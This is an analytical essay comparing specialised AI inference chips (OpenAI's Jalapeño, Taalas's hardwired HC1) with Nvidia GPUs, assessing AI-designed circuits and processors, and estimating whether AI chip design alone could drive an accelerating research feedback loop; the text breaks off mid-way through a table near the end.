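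OpenAI also gave up speed at higher precision. Jalapeño's peak speed is 13,400 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers and 3,400 trillion with 8-bit numbers, a drop to about a quarter, whereas most AI chips lose half. Tom's Hardware doubts that the chip's 4-bit format is precise enough for training. Within inference, though, the chip is quite general. As a joke, OpenAI's engineers showed Shan and colleagues the computer game Doom running on it.

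OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three open models. Each request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and the throughput figures appear to count both. Power is the rated power per chip package: 700 W for Jalapeño, 1,200 W for the GB200 and 1,400 W for the GB300. The last column is calculated from these figures, counting one compute die in Jalapeño and two in each Blackwell package.

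| Model | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kW | Blackwell, tokens per second per kW | Ratio per kW | Ratio per compute die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 (GB200) | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 (GB300) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 (GB300) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Per megawatt, that is 18.2 million tokens per second for Kimi K2.5, against 11.9 million. OpenAI also gives much larger ratios. Jalapeño had 56 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt when both ran Kimi K2.5 at 182 tokens per second for each user, the GB300's highest speed. But a GPU running at its highest speed per user serves very few users at once, so the 56-fold figure applies only to customers who insist on that speed.

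Design is only one cause of the 1.5- to 1.9-fold gain. Blackwell is made on an older 4 nm-class process, and its HBM3E memory delivers 8 terabytes per second per package, compared with 15.4 terabytes per second for Jalapeño's newer HBM4. Jalapeño's peak 4-bit throughput per watt is also about 1.8 times that of the GB300, so it could achieve the measured gains without using a larger fraction of its peak.

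Nvidia's Rubin is a fairer comparison because it also uses N3P and HBM4. Shan and colleagues give a peak of 17,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second for one Rubin die of similar size, at 900 to 1,150 W.

| | Jalapeño | Rubin, per die | Jalapeño relative to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit peak, trillion operations per second | 13,400 | 17,500 | 0.77 |
| 4-bit peak per watt, trillion operations per second | 19.1 | 15.2 to 19.4 | 0.98 to 1.26 |

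On the same process, then, the specialised chip has lower peak performance per wafer than the GPU and, at best, moderately higher peak performance per watt. To do better than that in practice, it has to run closer to its peak than the GPU does to its own.

Measurements suggest that building a chip for one kind of model helps, though nobody can tell yet by how much. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin had in results published in July 2026. Rubin used speculative decoding in that test, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. Jalapeño did not use this technique, which Shan and colleagues say makes tokens three to five times cheaper. The two chips produced about the same number of output tokens per dollar, and part of Jalapeño's result on that measure comes from Broadcom's lower profit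 margin.

Both chips were running immature software, and software changes can alter such results quickly. Jalapeño's throughput at some speeds more than doubled in less than two weeks on the same hardware. Rubin's early results came from engineering samples at the cloud company CoreWeave. Nvidia had not allowed SemiAnalysis to test Rubin the way OpenAI had allowed it to test Jalapeño.

OpenAI supplied Jalapeño's numbers, and Shan and colleagues watched the runs in its laboratory. The test used single questions with single answers, which Shan and colleagues consider much easier than the long, many-step sessions of AI agents, which reuse cached data in complicated ways. The models were not the newest open ones. Rubin systems were already reaching customers in August, while Jalapeño's production will grow gradually during 2027. However, the tests used the first version of the silicon, and a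 revised version should do about 25% more work per watt.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

Chips from Groq and Cerebras store weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the chip itself. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts these chips, and Etched's chip for transformer models, at 4 to 20 times the energy efficiency of conventional processors. Large models don't fit in that on-chip memory, though. NVIDIA now sells a Groq-based system to work alongside Rubin, so that the fast, specialized chips generate tokens while the GPUs do everything else.

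SRAM usually takes six transistors per bit because the chip must be able to overwrite each bit. A finished model's weights never change, so a designer can store them in read-only memory (ROM), where each bit is a permanent connection. The Canadian start-up Taalas did this for Llama-3.1-8B in its HC1 chip, which runs only that model.

*Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026) describes the ROM cell from Taalas's patent filing. The cell has one transistor, and a tiny vertical contact determines which wire the transistor connects to. The factory writes the weights into the chip when it prints the metal layers. Arithmetic circuits sit beside the cells, so each weight travels almost no distance before it is multiplied. The KV cache has to stay in SRAM.

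A fixed weight also makes the multiplier smaller. To multiply a number by five, for example, a circuit only has to add the number to four times itself, and it can get the fourfold value by shifting the bits, with no added logic. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for chips of this kind, puts the reduction in area per multiplication at 4.85-fold. Ljubisa Bajic, Taalas's chief executive, told The Next Platform (*Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026) that a single transistor in the HC1 stores four bits and does the associated multiplication, but he would not disclose how.

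The HC1 has 53 billion transistors on an 815 mm² chip made with TSMC's 6 nm process. That is fewer than seven transistors per weight, counting the whole chip. *BitROM* (2025) estimated that ROM-based computing would need over 100,000 mm² at 14 nm for a model with 7 billion weights, more than 120 times the HC1's area. The newer process accounts for perhaps a factor of three of that difference, so Taalas must have achieved the rest with a denser cell and fewer bits per weight.

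Taalas's HC1 chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* lists 1,936 for Cerebras and about 230 for Nvidia's H200 on the same model. Its reporter got almost 16,000 from Taalas's public demo. ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* gives 594 for the B200. An HC1 card uses about 200 W, and a server with ten of them uses 2,500 W. The chip has no HBM and needs no advanced packaging, which would be an advantage under a full freeze.

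Bajic acknowledges in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the model loses some quality. Taalas stored the model's weights in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, and plans to use a standard 4-bit format in its next generation, the HC2. In August 2026, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs.

### One user's speed and a wafer's output

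SemiAnalysis distinguishes interactivity, the speed each user sees, from throughput, the total tokens per second a chip produces for all users. Operators can trade one for the other on a GPU by changing the batch size. In NVIDIA's figures for OpenAI's open GPT-OSS model, a B200 reaches 1,000 tokens per second for a single user, or 60,000 per second in total when it serves many.

The A100 is a useful comparison for the HC1 because its die is about the same size and its 7 nm process is closely related to the HC1's. The table applies the A100's energy constants and its bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second to Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 tokens of context. The speeds are upper limits set by memory, and the energy figures leave out idle power. The 4-bit rows assume that weights, KV cache and arithmetic each use a quarter as much energy.

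| Chip | Users | Tokens per second, total | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 1 | 124 | 2,516 mJ |
| A100, 16-bit | 128 | 7,800 | 51 mJ |
| A100, 4-bit | 1 | 500 | 629 mJ |
| A100, 4-bit | 128 | 31,000 | 13 mJ |
| HC1 | 1 | 17,000 | 12 to 15 mJ |

For a single user, the HC1 is at least 34 times as fast as the A100 could be. With 128 users and 4-bit numbers, the six-year-old A100 could in principle produce more tokens than the HC1 from the same chip area, at a similar energy per token, because sharing each weight among 128 users saves most of what the HC1 saves. Real GPUs fall short of these theoretical limits, so the HC1 may still be well ahead in practice.

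The HC1 could also serve several users at once. While one layer of the network works on one user's token, the other layers can work on other users' tokens. But each user's KV cache needs 131 megabytes for 1,000 tokens of context at 16 bits. SRAM uses six transistors per bit, so that is 6.3 billion transistors, or 12% of the chip's total, compared with 3% for a 4-bit cache. Dozens of users with long conversations would need more SRAM than the chip has room for.

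The same distinction shrinks a much bolder claim. Liu and colleagues designed, but did not build, a 5 nm system of 16 chips with the weights of GPT-OSS 120B in their upper metal layers. Each of the model's neurons takes in 2,880 inputs, but a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. The wires therefore bring together all inputs that share a weight, and the circuit adds them first and multiplies once:

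*ax₁ + ax₂ + … + axₙ = a(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)*

That leaves 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. Liu and colleagues estimate 249,960 tokens per second and 36 tokens per joule, or 5,555 times the throughput and 1,047 times the energy efficiency of an H100. These ratios imply that their H100 produced only 45 tokens per second. In OpenAI's tests of the same model, the GB200 processed about 27,000 tokens per second per die and 45 per joule at the chip's rated power. The hardwired design would do worse on both measures, with 15,600 per die and 36 per joule. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hardwired design because most tokens in OpenAI's test were input, which GPUs process more efficiently than output, but the design still doesn't offer a thousandfold gain over a well-used GPU.

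### A model with a trillion weights

A hardwired version of a model with a trillion weights would need 125 dies at the HC1's density of 8 billion weights per die. Scaling up the design by Liu and colleagues gives 133 dies. Taalas told The Next Platform that its next generation will hold up to 20 billion weights per die, which would reduce the number to as few as 50.

Zuhair, a reporter for Wccftech, cites a Taalas figure of 12,000 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek R1 on 30 chips. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* describes that result as a simulation. If 50 dies ran a trillion-weight model at the same speed but served only one stream of tokens, 49 of them would be idle at any moment. The set would process 50 × 12,000 = 600,000 tokens per second if every die always had a token to work on.

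In measurements, the GB300 GPU reached 16,600 tokens per second per package, or 8,300 per die, on Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights. The weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so at least two packages (four dies) have to share them.

| Traffic, tokens per second | Hardwired dies | GB300 dies |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 50 | 4 |
| 415,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 600,000 | 50 | 72 |

The hardwired set needs less silicon only if at least 35 of its 50 dies are busy all the time, and even at full load it saves just under a third. At the HC1's present density, the set would need 2.5 times as many dies. Taalas may well do better by having several layers in each die work on different tokens at once, but it could do worse if the KV caches don't fit.

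Large models such as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek R1 are also poorly suited to hardwired chips because they use only a small part of their weights for each token. A GPU keeps the unused weights in HBM, but a hardwired chip needs logic wafer area for every weight.

A chip that uses more silicon per token could still be worthwhile if users will pay for speed. In OpenAI's tests, the GB300 reached at most 182 tokens per second for one user on Kimi K2.5, and no number of extra GPUs would raise that to 12,000. An AI agent that has to finish each step before starting the next would benefit from such speed.

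### How long a model lasts

A hardwired chip loses value when its model becomes outdated. The Next Web's *‘No one-size-fits-all’: AMD buys a startup that etches AI models into silicon* reports that new models now arrive almost monthly. Taalas says a new model changes only two of the chip's metal layers, so the factory can reuse the other masks. The company says it needs two months to turn a set of weights into working cards. Paresh Kharya, its vice president of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as a reasonable volume of custom chips for it. Liu and colleagues estimate that updating the weights in their 16-chip design would cost $44.3 million, compared with $184 million for the first version, because 60 of 70 mask layers are the same on every chip.

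Small changes to the model don't require a new chip. The HC1 supports low-rank adapters, small extra matrices in SRAM that adjust the model's behaviour. A company could use them to fine-tune a model for its customers, but not to turn it into a better model of a different size.

Cheap masks don't reduce the number of wafers needed. The weights in chips already installed in data centres can't be changed, so a new model needs a new set of dies. In the example above, a fully loaded hardwired die does 1.45 times as much work per second as a GPU die. If the GPU stays useful for five years, the hardwired die has to run the same model for about three and a half years to process as many tokens in total. A popular small model might stay in use that long in phones or call centres, but a leading company's best model almost certainly won't. Under a full freeze, the need for new wafers is a stronger objection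 to hardwired chips than the cost of a redesign.

GPUs become obsolete partly because better processes produce better GPUs. Without new processes, a flexible chip would probably stay in use for longer, which would further strengthen the case for flexible chips over specialized ones.

Training benefits least because every training step changes the weights, so they can't be in ROM. This is also true of reinforcement learning, where a model generates many answers and then learns from them. Although generating the answers resembles ordinary inference, each update makes the previous weights out of date. AI companies could still free up GPUs by hardwiring a fixed model that writes training data or helps with research.

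### What would survive a new kind of model

Shortening the path between memory and arithmetic is fairly safe, because any large neural network has to move numbers and multiply them. Within two months, OpenAI had Jalapeño running three models well, though it had not planned for them. For DeepSeek R1, an AI system wrote the code for a form of attention that OpenAI's engineers had never implemented. Jalapeño's matrix units also handle small matrices well. Shan and colleagues contrast them with the very large grids in chips by Google, Amazon and Etched, which can waste capacity when a model's dimensions don't fit the grid.

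Some operators use separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing answers, which is efficient as long as the ratio between the two workloads stays the same. That ratio has shifted repeatedly as chatbots turned into reasoning models and then agents, so OpenAI uses the same chips for both tasks.

Smaller number formats would remain useful only if the new models work well with them. A model that needs 8-bit numbers would run at a quarter of Jalapeño's peak.

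Circuits for one particular operation are riskier. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of a chip that devotes 30% of its area to a special function that later falls out of use. The other 70% would have to do 1.43 times as much work per square millimetre to match a chip without the function.

A chip with hardwired weights can't be reused for the next model, even if that model has the same structure and differs only in its weights. Taalas could still reuse its ROM cell, its design software and most of its masks to make the new chip. If the next model had a different structure, Taalas might also have to redo some of those masks, because the attention circuits and the SRAM are sized for one model.

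## What AI systems have achieved as chip designers

AI can make chip design faster and the chips themselves better. Only better chips are evidence of how much room for improvement remains without new manufacturing processes or fabs. Faster design affects how soon designers could use up that room. If a model finds in a month a circuit that engineers would have found in a year, the chip improves sooner, but its best possible version stays the same.

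In 2021, Google researchers published a machine-learning method, later named AlphaChip, for placing a chip's large memory blocks. They reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those that human experts took months to make. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found that older optimisation software often did as well or better. Google replied that the San Diego team had skipped AlphaChip's pre-training and given it too little computing power. AlphaChip clearly works, since Google uses it for its own AI chips, but whether its layouts are better depends on what they are compared with.

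### Rewriting arithmetic circuits

OpenAI published its most detailed results in November 2026, in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. They cover circuits in its own Jalapeño chip and in AMD chips. OpenAI started using its models on Jalapeño in early 2025. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 names GPT-4o as the first model used, in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), while the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 names o3-mini, in *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*. Both are much less capable than today's models.

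| Circuit | Reported improvement |
|---|---|
| One multiplier in Jalapeño | 15% less cell area, and a result after one clock cycle instead of two |
| One adder in Jalapeño | 15% less cell area, still two cycles |
| Jalapeño's vector units as a whole | About 13% less cell area |
| Jalapeño's matrix units as a whole | About 10% less cell area |
| Circuits in AMD's flagship GPU | Up to 14% better PPA |
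| Circuits in AMD's next flagship CPU | Single-digit percentage gain in PPA |

Cell area is the total area of the standard cells, the ready-made logic gates that design software assembles into a circuit. It excludes large memory blocks and the gaps between cells.

雷峰网 illustrates the kind of change involved with a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the products. If the circuit adds them one after another, it needs 15 additions in a row. If it adds them in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, it still does 15 additions but finishes in four rounds. Engineers divide such a calculation into stages and put registers between them, which hold the intermediate values until the next clock cycle. The number of bits to hold depends on where the registers go:

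| Registers placed after | Values to hold | Bits per value | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The multiplications | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| The first round of additions | 8 | 17 | 136 |
| The second round | 4 | 18 | 72 |
| The third round | 2 | 19 | 38 |

Placing the registers later saves area, but more of the calculation then has to fit into one clock cycle. Ordinary design software simplifies the logic between registers but has much less freedom to reorganise the pipeline stages. OpenAI's models rewrite the RTL code, so they can change both the logic and the stages. They also tried sharing hardware between operations. OpenAI has not released the circuits, so outsiders can't tell which changes saved the most.

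Moving or deleting a register can introduce errors that simple tests miss. A neighbouring circuit may be designed to receive the answer after two cycles, not one. A deleted register may also have been the only place to hold a result while the next stage was paused. In the work with AMD, software from the design-tool company Synopsys checked that each rewritten block still behaved like the original, and estimated its power, performance and area. For Jalapeño, tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements.

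The AMD result is more surprising because AMD's engineers had already refined those circuits for years. According to 雷峰网, even another 1% or 2% improvement usually takes a lot of work at that stage. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it recently sent to the fab and plans to use others in later versions.

OpenAI describes the 14% improvement in AMD's GPU design as about a year of normal engineering progress, achieved in under five months. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) qualifies that comparison with "allegedly." If it is right, the models worked at least 2.4 times as fast as engineers would have. In Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly describes improvements to Jalapeño that human designers would have needed weeks to find. These results show that mature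 circuits could still be improved by 10% to 15%, but not that AI found improvements engineers couldn't have found with enough time.

### What a smaller circuit does for a whole chip

A gain in one block matters in proportion to the block's share of the chip. If a block takes up a share *s* of the area and shrinks by a fraction *r*, then

*gain in work per wafer = 1 ÷ (1 − s × r)*

The same formula gives the gain per joule if *s* is the block's share of the power and *r* is the fraction of its power saved.

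Suppose matrix units take up 30% of a chip's area and use 40% of its power, and vector units account for 10% of each. These shares are invented, but the power shares add up to 50%, which is about the share that arithmetic used in Nvidia's experimental chip. Suppose also that each unit's area falls by the percentage OpenAI gives for Jalapeño, and that its power falls by the same percentage, although OpenAI gives no figure for power. The designers can then make the chip smaller, or keep its size and fill the free space with more matrix units.

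| | Original chip | Smaller chip | Same size, more matrix units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 100 | 95.7 | 100 |
| Power | 100 | 94.7 | 100.4 |
| Peak matrix speed | 100 | 100 | 116 |
| Peak per wafer, relative to the original | 1 | 1.04 | 1.16 |
| Peak per joule, relative to the original | 1 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

OpenAI seems to have done something like what the last column describes, since it wrote in August that AI's work on the arithmetic circuits let the team fit more computing performance into the chip. The extra matrix units would speed up training and the processing of long prompts, but they would barely speed up decoding with small batches, because the chip would spend that time waiting for data from memory.

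AMD's 14% is harder to convert into a gain for the whole chip, because OpenAI hasn't said how much of it is lower power, higher speed or smaller area, and because it is the best result on selected circuits. If those circuits took up 10% of the GPU's area and power, reducing both by 14% would save 1.4% of the whole chip's area and power. If every circuit on the chip shrank by 14%, work per wafer would rise by 16%.

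Some of the saving can also disappear when engineers lay out the chip. Two circuits that share one adder need fewer gates, but they need longer wires and extra switches to direct the data. AMD's changes have not yet been measured on finished chips.

AI's largest percentage gain on Jalapeño was in software, not chip design. OpenAI reports that AI-written code for selected parts of the language model GPT-OSS ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts.

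### Small processors as a test for models

OpenAI also compared five of its models on two open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both use RISC-V, a processor instruction set that anyone can use for free. In one task, a model had to make the existing RTL code faster. In the other, it had to design the core from only a written specification and a template for the connections.

A design scored zero if it failed the functional checks or took up more than 16 times the area of the original core. Otherwise, its score depended on how many instructions it completed per clock cycle in programs the model hadn't seen, and on an estimate of its clock speed. OpenAI scored 9,881 runs.

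Using about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score for improving the existing code of both cores. On PicoRV32, it averaged about twice GPT-6 Astra's score. So models are still quickly getting better at improving circuits. The figures for Jalapeño, which began with a much weaker model, may therefore understate what a current model could do.

All five models scored higher when they started from the specification than from existing code. GPT-6.2 Astra's normalised score averaged above 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex. This may be because existing code limits a model to small changes, while a specification lets it choose its own pipeline stages and arithmetic units. But the new designs could also leave out features of the originals, such as performance counters and some extra instructions, a limitation that OpenAI mentions, according to 凤凰网.

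The scores are a poor measure of work per wafer because the area limit is loose. A core with 16 times the area and four times the speed would pass, even though a wafer of such cores would do only a quarter as much work as a wafer of the originals. PicoRV32 is also an easy core to speed up, since its designers wanted it to be small, not fast. The clock speeds are estimates from before layout, when wire lengths are still unknown.

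### Frostbite

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, gave its AI systems much more freedom. Its *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a general-purpose processor for which the AI systems developed the instruction set, compiler, architecture, RTL code, tests and final layout. The company reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern conventional core, far more than OpenAI's circuit-level gains.

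Frostbite runs programs as interaction nets, a model of computation from 1990. A program is a graph of connected nodes, and the processor computes by replacing pairs of nodes with new ones according to fixed rules. Each node has one principal port, and the processor can replace two nodes only when their principal ports are connected to each other. Each node can therefore belong to at most one such pair at a time, and the processor can replace the pairs in any order, or all at once, with the same result.

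Ordinary programs can read and change shared data at almost any point, so a conventional processor has to work out while running which instructions depend on each other. In an interaction net, the connections already show which steps depend on each other. In Architect Labs' example, the task is to place five queens on a five-by-five board so that none attacks another. Solving this takes 3,183 replacements, but the longest chain of dependent ones is only 262 steps long, so about 12 can happen at a time on average. Each value also has a single owner, so the processor can keep it in a small memory close to where it will be used.

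The AI agents began by reading research papers and building simple models of possible designs. They wrote a 141-page proposal, but many of its estimates were far off, so Architect Labs deleted it after the first version of the RTL code. *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company considered 58 design ideas and kept 37.

People still chose what Frostbite should be good at, as TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) points out. They picked 25 test programs, and the agents could tune the design on only ten. The gain on the 15 held-out programs was 3.83-fold, according to *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026). The overall gain was 4.59-fold, so the gain on the ten tuned programs must have been roughly 5.7- to 6-fold, depending on the type of average. Tuning therefore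 explains part of the overall gain, and 3.83 is the better estimate for new programs. Even that may be slightly high, because the held-out programs resemble the tuned ones. For example, the agents tuned on mergesort, and the held-out set contains two other sorting methods.

Architect Labs calls the baseline a "modern, silicon-proven superscalar CPU", while Downing calls it an in-order core. It can be both, because a core can start several instructions in one cycle (superscalar) and still start them in the order the program lists them (in-order). The fastest desktop and server processors reorder instructions to find more work to do at once, which takes a lot of extra circuitry. Architect Labs claims that avoiding this circuitry is one of the advantages of interaction nets, but in-order cores avoid it too. In-order cores are often quite efficient, so the baseline isn't necessarily weak on performance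 per watt, but the comparison doesn't show how Frostbite would perform against a large server core.

Small test programs probably help Frostbite. The company shrank three of them, including a sorting program, to 1/64 of their size in a standard benchmark collection. Small programs need less data, so more of it fits into memories right beside the circuits. At full size, more of the energy would go to moving data over longer distances, which an interaction net can't avoid.

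Nobody has manufactured Frostbite, a CPU designed by AI, yet. *Frostbite, la CPU progettata dall'AI promette 4,59x per watt* (Dosi, 2026) describes it as a 7 nm design with results from simulation. A finished layout makes such estimates more reliable than a sketch would, but a real chip could still run slower or use more power than simulated.

Even if a real chip matched the simulation, a similar gain would be unlikely in an AI accelerator. Frostbite reduces the energy used to work out what to do next and to find the data, both of which take a lot of energy in a general-purpose processor. In matrix arithmetic, Nvidia has already eliminated most of the energy used for the first task, and eliminating the rest would bring only a 1.11-fold gain.

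Interaction nets also fit matrix multiplication poorly. They use each value exactly once, so a program has to copy any number it needs again. Matrix multiplication uses every number many times, and systolic arrays save energy by exploiting that reuse. Frostbite's approach might be more useful for the irregular work around the matrix units, or for the ordinary processors beside AI chips in data centres.

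### Nine months, sixteen months and two weeks

The evidence that AI speeds up design is stronger, though companies measure design time between different starting and ending points. OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Jon Peddie Research counts roughly 16 months, from a blank sheet in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025.

The two figures fit together if the longer one includes planning and the shorter one starts with detailed design. Nine months before November 2025 is February 2025, about when OpenAI started using its models on the chip. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the nine months as "from design to production", but that can't mean mass production, since the company planned its first deployment for the end of 2026. Jalapeño will have taken about two and a half years from the start of the project to first deployment.

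Roach (2026), in *'This is how AI should be used'*, reports that OpenAI cut the typical chip development time in half. AI helped the team try more versions of a circuit and shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and checking. It is unclear how much of the saving came from AI. SemiAnalysis thinks AI did speed up the work, but also credits a large budget, pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team. Broadcom's experience with custom chips must have helped as well.

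Architect Labs reports a much shorter time for Redwood, an AI accelerator for robots, drones and similar devices that it presented in August 2026. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company's AI system then produced all the RTL code, tests, firmware and programs for running neural networks in under two weeks, according to a company press release. The system can also turn a changed specification into a new, tested design in under 48 hours, not counting some slow tests of the whole chip.

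Those two weeks didn't include writing the specification or produce a tape-out. Redwood runs on a rewirable FPGA at 250 megahertz. That is enough to run language models such as Qwen and show that the logic works, but engineers would still have to lay out the chip for a specific manufacturing process and have it made. Redwood is also a much smaller project than Jalapeño, which has to work with HBM and a network of other chips.

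The company also claims better performance. It projects that on Samsung's 8 nm process Redwood would have 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, at 1.9 times lower power. That is about 3.3 times the work per joule (the press release gives 3.4). But the Jetson figures are measurements of a product that can run many kinds of programs, while Redwood's are projections for a more specialised chip. People also wrote Redwood's architectural specification, so not all of the efficiency can be attributed to the AI system. Redwood is therefore better evidence of how fast AI can turn an architecture into working logic than of how good an architecture AI can invent.

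### Little room left, or a narrow search?

OpenAI's gains on mature circuits could mean that designers have few improvements left to find, which would fit the accelerator wall that Fuchs and Wentzlaff described. Engineers have been improving multipliers for decades, and models that can try far more variants than a person cut the area of Jalapeño's matrix units by only about 10%.

A rough calculation suggests that AI systems can't keep shrinking the same arithmetic circuits for long, and a tenfold gain from better multipliers alone looks out of reach however good the models become. At 14% per round, a tenfold reduction would take about 15 rounds of rewriting. Ho and colleagues put a 16-bit multiplier at about 4,800 transistors, so a tenfold reduction would leave 480. The simplest way to multiply two 16-bit numbers starts by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other. That step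 takes 256 logic gates, or at least 1,024 transistors in ordinary CMOS logic, not counting the transistors needed for addition. Cleverer methods need fewer of these gates but require other circuits.

This result is hard to apply to whole chips because OpenAI's models were allowed to change little. In the AMD work, each new block had to behave like the one it replaced, which would rule out switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers because the results would differ. Nvidia's largest past gains came from number formats and new instructions. A search that preserves the function of every block can't find either kind of improvement, or a better way to divide a chip between memory and arithmetic.

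The 10% to 15% seems best treated as an estimate of how much the circuits can still improve, not AI chips as a whole. Better models might get somewhat more out of the circuits. The results where AI systems had more freedom don't show how much the architecture can still improve. The RISC-V cores and Frostbite's baseline had much more waste to remove than a modern matrix unit does, and Redwood's designers compared it with a more general product.

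A more informative test would let AI systems choose the architecture of a data-centre accelerator from scratch, then compare the finished chip with the best human design that uses the same process, memory and number format. OpenAI is working with Synopsys to train a model, GPT-Synopsys, to use professional design tools itself, which would make such a test easier to attempt. Jalapeño and Redwood, the chips that have come closest to this test so far, both started from architectures in which people made the main decisions.

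## Whether design gains alone could sustain a large research speed-up

AI systems that design chips may end up running on them. A better chip runs more copies of the AI system, the extra copies do more design work, and the next chip arrives sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions in passing an older loop of this kind, in which better chips run better chip design tools. But people still did most of the work in that loop, and their number didn't grow with chip speed. If AI did nearly all the work, the loop could in principle speed itself up. With a fixed manufacturing process and wafer supply, whether it would depends on how much performance extra research brings and how much improvement is left.

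### When the loop would accelerate

In Forethought's essay on intelligence explosions, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. They roughly estimate each loop's chance of accelerating on its own once AI does all the work in it, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance of accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
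| Software | Training methods, data, ways of using a model | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Chip designs, processes, factory machines | Many months to bring new technology into fabs and make the chips | 65% |
| Chip production | The number of fabs and chips | Years to build a fab | 80% |

For software and chip technology combined, the figure is 75%.

A loop accelerates if each doubling of performance takes less time than the one before. Each doubling needs more research than the last because improvements get harder to find, but it also allows more AI researchers to run. The net effect is acceleration if doubling the research input more than doubles the output.

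Suppose each doubling of research input brings five doublings of chip performance. After those five doublings, the same number of chips can run 32 times as many AI researchers. Keeping up the old pace takes only twice as many, so the pace can rise 16-fold. In general, if *r* is the number of doublings of output per doubling of input,

*time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)*

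This assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With *r* = 5, each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before. With *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time, and with *r* = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before.

### Where the five doublings come from

The 65% for chip technology is based on the industry's history. Forethought estimates that each doubling of all hardware research inputs came with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. It expects fewer doublings in future, because AI would add thinking but not laboratories or equipment, and because physical limits are getting closer. It still thinks each doubling of inputs is likely to bring more than one.

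The researcher Carl Shulman had already made this argument in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Davidson thanks Shulman in the earlier *Takeoff speeds report* for introducing many of the core ideas. Shulman pointed to a period in which computing per dollar rose a million-fold (19.9 doublings) while the research workforce grew 18-fold (4.2 doublings), or about 4.8 doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of researchers. He argued that if AI systems did the research, an 18-fold rise in the demand for labour would be trivial next to a million-fold rise in the supply. He thought the return on added researchers had fallen somewhat since then, though less than one might expect, because the workforce had also been growing more slowly.

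The 18-fold figure comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* uses it to make a more pessimistic point, that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The two readings are compatible because computing power grew much more than research productivity fell, so it could have made up for the fall if computers had been able to do the research.

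Bloom and colleagues measured density, the number of transistors in a given area, which makes their estimate hard to apply to chip design on a fixed process. Density rises when process engineers and machine builders make smaller transistors, and a full freeze rules that out. FLOP per dollar is a broader measure, but it combines the work of different companies. Shulman counted tens of thousands of people designing chips at Nvidia, more than 70,000 employees at TSMC and others at suppliers such as ASML. Five doublings is therefore the return to the whole industry's research, and process research could have a high return even if chip design had a low one.

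The companies also differ in how quickly their research can be put to use. Forethought notes in an appendix that fabs can often start making a new chip design without delay, while improved EUV machines first have to be built and installed. In an online discussion of the essay, a reader objected that "months" was too short for chip technology as a whole, because ASML's improvements often require new fabs. Forethought agreed, which means that part of the chip technology loop depends on fab construction. Under the construction freeze, chipmakers could install new machines only in existing buildings, and under the full freeze they could not install any.

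The same reader pointed out that the essay measures how much chips could improve per joule, but the cost of chips limits AI companies more than energy does. Cheaper manufacturing might add a few more orders of magnitude of improvement. Forethought accepted this too, but a full freeze would also rule out most of those savings.

### Returns to design alone

Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's gains allows a rough estimate of how much design output grows with design effort. Between 2012 and 2024, design improvements multiplied performance per wafer by about 280, or 8.1 doublings. The growth in design effort over those years is much less certain. Dylan Patel's remark that the number of chip designers has hardly grown suggests a small increase, but Nvidia employs far more engineers than it did in 2012, many of whom work on software or networking. The table therefore uses three assumed values for the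 growth in effort and divides the doublings of output by the doublings of effort for each.

| Design gain per wafer, 2012 to 2024 | Doublings | Return if effort grew 4-fold | If 8-fold | If 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (280-fold) | 8.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
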